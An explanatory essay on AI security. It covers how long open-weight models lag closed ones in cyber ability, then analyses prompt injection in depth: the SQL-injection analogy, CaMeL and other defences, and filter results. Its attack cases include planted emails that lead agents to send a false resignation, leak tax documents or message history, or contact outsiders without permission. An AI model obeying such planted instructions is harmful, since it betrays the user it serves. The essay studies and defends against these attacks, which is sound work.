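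Even when open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months, the difference in ability can be large. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen since it began testing, which prompted international warnings. When GLM-5.2 came out two months later, CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged it significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. At the lag Barry measured, open-weight models would catch up with the two April models by about October or November, so restricting Mythos Preview could give defenders a head start of only about half a year.

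There is some evidence that people who misuse AI have so far relied on less powerful models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of them, a distillation campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos models. But Anthropic selected these cases from the misuse it had detected, and some of the people involved may have found the cheaper models good enough.

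### How to use a few months' delay

The strictest approach is to stop dangerous models from spreading at all. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this by analogy with nuclear weapons. They would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into the models. They argue that enough people want to commit mass murder for some to try it with AI, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions.

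In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of this but thinks the policy can't last. Building the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. An ability that first needs a huge computing centre may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a bomb that needs less uranium every year. Because ordinary soil contains a little uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Restrictions would have to become more intrusive while stopping fewer people.

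Toner instead calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help power companies strengthen their networks, extend the screening of DNA orders and prepare vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner supports short delays before dangerous abilities are released openly and better forecasts of which abilities are coming, because both lengthen the buffer. But Toner expects the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

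In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared. They also worry that, to keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would eventually have to license models and restrict open-weight releases. The US government tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way in the 1990s. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

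Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, by which they mean a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. They admit that this took time, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also think governments find resilience unappealing because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas an order to a few AI companies needs neither.

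Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and Toner favours temporary delays. Both positions leave room for programmes like Daybreak, but it is less clear how much anyone can do in three to seven months. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, doubts that defenders can keep up, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. On that view, nobody should openly release models with dangerous abilities. Yet the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly leaves out open ones. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that defenders use open models too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach.

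Events at the end of October 2026 tested some of these claims. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier view of the danger after a wave of serious software flaws, known as "Black October", came to light. He thought the most likely explanation was that far more people were now working to find and fix flaws, and he took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that defences were responding. The disclosures also give attackers more flaws to exploit. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that an open-weight model could exploit flaws after a fix was published but before it reached users' computers.

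Most hospitals cannot replace old equipment in a few months, but the maintainers of a widely used program can find and repair many of its flaws in that time. Early access therefore protects more people when it goes to those maintainers than when it goes to a company that checks only its own network. Open-source maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. A hospital that would never qualify for Red Team Access also benefits from the maintainers' repairs, provided it installs the updates before attackers study them.

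## Prompt injection: filtering text or limiting what an agent can do

Checking a user's identity doesn't help when the harmful instruction comes from somebody else. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise her unread email, and one message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to send her tax documents to an outside address. The assistant can open her files and send mail, so if it follows the stranger's instruction, the stranger gets her documents. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows that text as an instruction. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but here the user is the victim, and she may never find out because she sees only a summary of her email.

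An agent is an assistant that can act as well as write. Its language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one continuous text, and can't reliably distinguish instructions from material to read. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named this problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older flaw in which databases ran text from strangers as commands.

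### How databases separated commands from data

Programs give commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets people look up an order by surname, and a careless programmer has the site paste whatever they type between two quotation marks:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '...'

A visitor who types a quotation mark closes the quoted part early, and the database reads the rest of what they typed as part of the command. An attacker who knows SQL could use this to copy or erase the whole table.

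Many programmers responded by filtering out suspicious characters, but this kept failing. Removing quotation marks corrupts names such as O'Brien. An order number may be pasted into a command without quotation marks around it, so an attacker can change the command without typing one. Computers can also encode the same character in several ways, and a filter may recognise only some of them. Text that one page stores safely can still do damage when another page retrieves it and pastes it into a new command.

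A parameterised query removes the need for a filter. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and sends the surname separately:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?

The database determines what the command does without using the surname, then treats the surname as a value whatever characters it contains. O'Brien can find her order, and the attacker's text is handled as a surname that matches no customer.

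Placeholders work only where programmers use them. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traced the history of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to make safer methods the default. He says it is now rare in websites. But in 2023 criminals used it against MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. Placeholders can stand only for values, so if a site lets visitors choose which column to sort by, the programmer still has to check the choice against a list of permitted columns.

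### Training agents to ignore planted instructions

David C thinks language models have nothing equivalent to the placeholder. A database handles commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the email as untrusted or training the model to give it less weight, but neither method creates a firm boundary between instructions and data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

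OpenAI came to a similar view while defending ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which an agent can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model that writes an injection, tests it on a simulated agent and uses the agent's reasoning to improve it. In one case the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive the user's resignation instead. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

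OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read reasoning that they can't. But finding more attacks doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and that a big collection may contain the same attack many times.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition that tested trained models against people who adapt their attacks. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more about each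 agent's task than a real attacker usually would, so success rates in ordinary use are probably lower. But successes continued at a steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

Separate filters produce false positives, as spam filters do, and the problem is worse because ordinary web pages and emails are full of harmless instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without a filter, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard stopped them all, but the agent then completed only 54.4% of its normal tasks, down from 89.5%, and attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

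Statements from 2026 are no more hopeful. In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that fraudsters use on people. In June, a researcher from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). Rescorla wrote in July that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

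### CaMeL makes the plan first

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich took the second approach in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Willison explains it with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A language model, the planner, reads only the owner's request. It turns the request into a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder there.
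2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email. The planner never sees it.
3. A second language model reads the email. It can't send mail or use any other tool, and it can return only an email address.
4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address against the owner's rules. If she already trusts it, the reminder goes out. If not, the assistant asks her.

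An instruction to forward her tax documents has no effect, however the stranger words it, because the program has no step that forwards them. The plan corresponds to the SQL command, and the address corresponds to the value that fills the placeholder.

The stranger might still trick the second model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL's designers pointed out this weakness in the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, which didn't track where each piece of data came from. They added steps 4 and 5 to address it.

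The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks such as paying bills and booking travel. CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" this benchmark, and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) agrees that almost no attacks succeeded while the agent remained useful. The designers did not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and an owner who gets too many requests may start to approve everything. If an assistant makes 20 requests a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the owner will see about one malicious request every 500 days.

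### Tasks that a fixed plan can't finish

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan nearly all of its tasks in advance. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 require a change of plan. Many real tasks require such changes. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to collect sales figures from a billing service. The service has moved to a new address, so an agent that can't revise its plan will fail every time it tries. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because a programmer learns what to fix next only by reading the latest error message.

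Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties. These are their results for agents running GPT-4o, an older model that they chose partly because newer ones have probably trained on the standard attack they used:

| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
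| Spotlighting | labels outside text as untrusted | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | filter | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | filter | 10% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | filter | 0% | 1% |
| CaMeL | fixed plan | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | plan that a checker can update | 30% | 1% |

CaMeL's design led it to block every attack but finish none of the tasks, so it was no safer than an agent that does nothing. Because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, the result doesn't show what share of everyday work CaMeL could handle. Two of the filters did almost as badly on the tasks without offering CaMeL's guarantee. DRIFT kept more than half of the undefended agent's ability, which suggests that some compromise between safety and usefulness is possible.

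A planner can also try to prepare for everything that might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of the steps never ran. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this restriction.

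An attacker can't add a branch to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. In one test by Foerster and colleagues, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan said to close any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the advertisement, which led to the attacker's site. A fixed plan therefore limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but doesn't stop an attacker from misleading it about what is on the screen.

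The permission rules can also block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. Xiang and colleagues discuss a CaMeL rule that lets the agent send money only to a recipient the user has named. If she asks it to pay the bill in a company's email, the rule blocks the payment because the account details come from the email. If she asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the rule allows the payment, even if the agent looked up the price on a web page where someone had planted a much larger figure.

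### Removing one dangerous ability

Some limits are simpler than a planner and an interpreter. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can leak its owner's secrets, and removing any one of them prevents that kind of leak. For example, an assistant that summarises email but can't send anything or open a web link has no way to pass on the tax documents. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent browses without access to the user's accounts.

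David C passes on a broader rule, that an agent reading someone's text should have only the powers its owner would give that person. For example, an agent shouldn't be able to delete files while reading a stranger's email, because its owner wouldn't let a stranger delete them. This rule covers harm that the trifecta leaves out, such as the false resignation, which revealed no secrets. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs that also make an agent safer by removing its ability to carry out arbitrary tasks.

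Such rules are robust because no message can give an agent a power it doesn't have. They also cover many kinds of misuse, whether a stranger wants the agent to share documents, send money or submit its owner's resignation. But they rule out some of the assistants that people most want, such as one that answers email, which has to read messages from strangers, know its owner's business and write back.

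### When an email is supposed to change the plan

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data addresses the wrong problem. In their example, an employee's AI assistant handles travel refunds, and someone emails to request one, adding that the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious command, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores everything in the email will also ignore genuine approvals.

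They support this with a short proof. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a real approval and one with a false approval that it has no means of checking. Whatever its policy, the agent must act with the same probability, p, in both:

share of honest requests refused + share of attacks carried out = (1 − p) + p = 1

If 10 out of 1,000 such requests are false and the agent acts on 90% of all 1,000, it will carry out 9 attacks and refuse 99 honest requests. A stricter policy can only reduce the number of attacks by refusing more honest requests. Better training can't help, because the agent has no information that distinguishes false requests from honest ones.

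The proof applies only to claims that the agent can't check, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show how common these are. The assistant could look up the approval in the company's expense system. It could also require an authenticated email from the head of department, though a hijacked account would pass that check. Each check means the proof no longer applies to some requests, so the result is less bleak than the paper's title. But every check needs a trustworthy record to consult, and there is often no such record for a message from a stranger.

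Their experiments show how far agents are from even this limit. An automated attacker that knew the assistant's instructions repeatedly revised emails that misrepresented the situation. It got an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Two injection filters did no better than guessing at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed permission from ordinary requests. Training also had mixed effects. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, was one of the better performers in the tests by Li and colleagues, with 55% of tasks completed and 9% of attacks successful. But it replied to 88% of emails that falsely claimed the user's permission, compared with 54% for the model it was based on.

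Users can reduce the risk by giving narrower instructions. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran tests with no attacker, in which a colleague's email asked the assistant to do one thing it could carry out and to contact an outsider, which it had no permission to do. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, this fell to 12%.

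Xiang and colleagues propose a compromise for agents that must change their plans. The agent suggests a specific change, such as replacing the old billing address with the new one, and a second model judges the suggestion without reading the web page or email that prompted it. A person decides the ambiguous cases. They accept that this gives no complete guarantee, and compare the agent to a human assistant, who also makes mistakes but can be made hard to fool.

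### What companies and attackers are doing now

OpenAI's published defences for Atlas combine training and monitoring with limits on the agent. The agent asks for confirmation before steps such as buying something or sending an email, and OpenAI advises users to give it specific tasks and to keep it logged out where they can. None of these measures requires the agent to fix its plan in advance, which would be hard for a browser meant to work on any website.

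Confirmation helps only if it covers the dangerous step. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to WhatsApp and to a second tool that supposedly supplied random facts. The second tool later changed its description to text that led the agent to send the user's message history to an attacker. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so there was no new tool to approve. A rule about the recipient, like the one in CaMeL's last step, would have had a better chance of stopping this because the attacker's phone number was new.

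Attacks outside the laboratory seem to be growing, but the evidence is thin. SmarterArticles cites the security company Check Point, which detected about five times as many injections in May 2026 as in March, close to 1% of all the prompts it observed. Check Point sells protection against them, and a count of detections doesn't show how many worked. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way. But when Microsoft searched email for hidden instructions to AI assistants, it mostly found the loan scam that used invisible characters to get past spam filters.

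David C fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection, when they built the flaw into much of the web before taking it seriously. This time they can't count on a later fix as complete as the parameterised query. He suggests that if a business can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has limited an agent's powers, the job may not suit a language model.
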